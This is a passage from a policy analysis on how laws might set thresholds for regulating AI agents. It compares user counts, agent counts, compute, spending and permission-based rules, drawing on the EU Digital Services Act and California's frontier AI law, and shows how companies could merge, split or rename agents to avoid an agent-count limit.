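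The EU's Digital Services Act measures online platforms and search engines by how many people use them. Its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Its counting rules are more careful than those behind any published total of agents. Platforms average the figure over six months and publish an update at least twice a year. They should, where possible, count a person who uses both the app and the website only once. They should also leave out people who see the platform's content only through another service, such as a search engine.

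The Act lets platforms leave bots and scrapers out of their user counts if they can do so without tracking people further. This rule was reasonable when most bots collected pages in bulk, but it is harder to apply to an agent that shops for its owner. If a million people stopped visiting a marketplace and sent agents instead, the marketplace might report a million fewer users while selling the same goods to the same people.

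California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, uses thresholds for training compute and revenue. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Those developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law therefore covers agents that never reach a customer, but the number of agents doesn't affect whether a developer must comply.

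### A limit of 100 registered agents

A threshold based on agents would be easy to write, but companies could avoid it in several ways. Suppose a law requires a yearly independent audit of any company with more than 100 registered agents. An insurance company has 120 agents that each handle 50 claims a day, or 6,000 in total.

The company could avoid the audit by merging its 120 agents into 60 that each handle 100 claims a day, dividing them equally between two subsidiaries, or renaming 30 of them "automated workflows" and registering the other 90. In each case it would still handle 6,000 claims a day with the same models. A competitor whose single agent handles 50,000 claims a day would not need an audit either.

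Merging agents to stay under a limit could make the company less safe. If one agent reads medical records and another pays claims, an attacker who takes over the first can't send money. Merging them would give one agent both powers. A limit on machine identities would have a similar effect, because the easiest way to comply would be to let many agents share one account.

Other units react differently:

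| Unit | Easiest way to lower the count | What changes in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definitions | merge agents, or call them something else | very little |
| Instances started | use fewer sub-agents and longer runs | the work may take longer |
| Instances running at once | put jobs in a queue | fewer agents act at the same moment |
| Machine identities | share accounts | it becomes harder to trace actions |
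| Users | divide a service into several | little, unless the law adds them up |
| Computing power used | switch to a more efficient model | the same work may continue |
| Spending | buy through affiliates, or wait for lower prices | very little |

The row for instances running at once is unusual because the easiest way to avoid the rule also partly achieves its purpose. If the rule is meant to reduce the risk of thousands of agents acting together, a company that spreads their work over the night has reduced that risk. Moving half of the agents to a subsidiary would reduce it less if the two groups could share what they found.

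Better drafting can prevent some of this. A law can add up the agents of companies under common ownership, much as California does with revenue. It can also define an agent by what the software does, so that renaming it makes no difference. Merging agents is harder to deal with, because companies also do it for good reasons, and a regulator would have to guess the company's reason.

### Compute, users and spending instead

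Many people would therefore leave agents out of the threshold. Computing power, users and spending are already recorded for other reasons. For example, a cloud provider bills for the hours its chips run, and an accountant checks a company's revenue. Understating these quantities may mean falsifying an invoice or an account, whereas merging two agents to lower the count is legal. Inflating these quantities also costs money, unlike registering extra agents for free.

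Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. The computing power a company uses to run its models more closely tracks how much its agents do, and the available chips limit it. A threshold on the computing power used to run models would capture a developer's growth from ten copies to ten million, which the EU's and California's training compute thresholds do not.

The usual objection is that these measures don't reflect what agents do. A thousand agents that summarise meetings may use far more computing power than one that approves loans. User counts work badly for agents that have no users. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem as part of its own research, so they may not have added any customers to its figures.

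A spending limit also loosens quickly because prices fall so fast. If the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold per year, as Epoch AI estimates, a company that stayed just below a $1 million limit could run about 13 times as many equally capable agents a year later. A legislator would have to lower the limit every year to keep covering the same amount of activity. A limit on computing power would loosen too as models became more efficient.

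A rule could apply to agents based on what they have permission to do, and use their number only to decide how strict the duties should be. China's guidelines partly do this by reserving filing for sensitive sectors, and Chan and co-authors do something similar when they single out financial transactions. Under such a rule, an agent that can approve loans would need a registry entry whether its owner ran one copy or a thousand, and a lender running a thousand might also need an audit. A lender couldn't avoid registration by splitting or renaming the agent, because at least one of the resulting agents would still need permission to approve loans.
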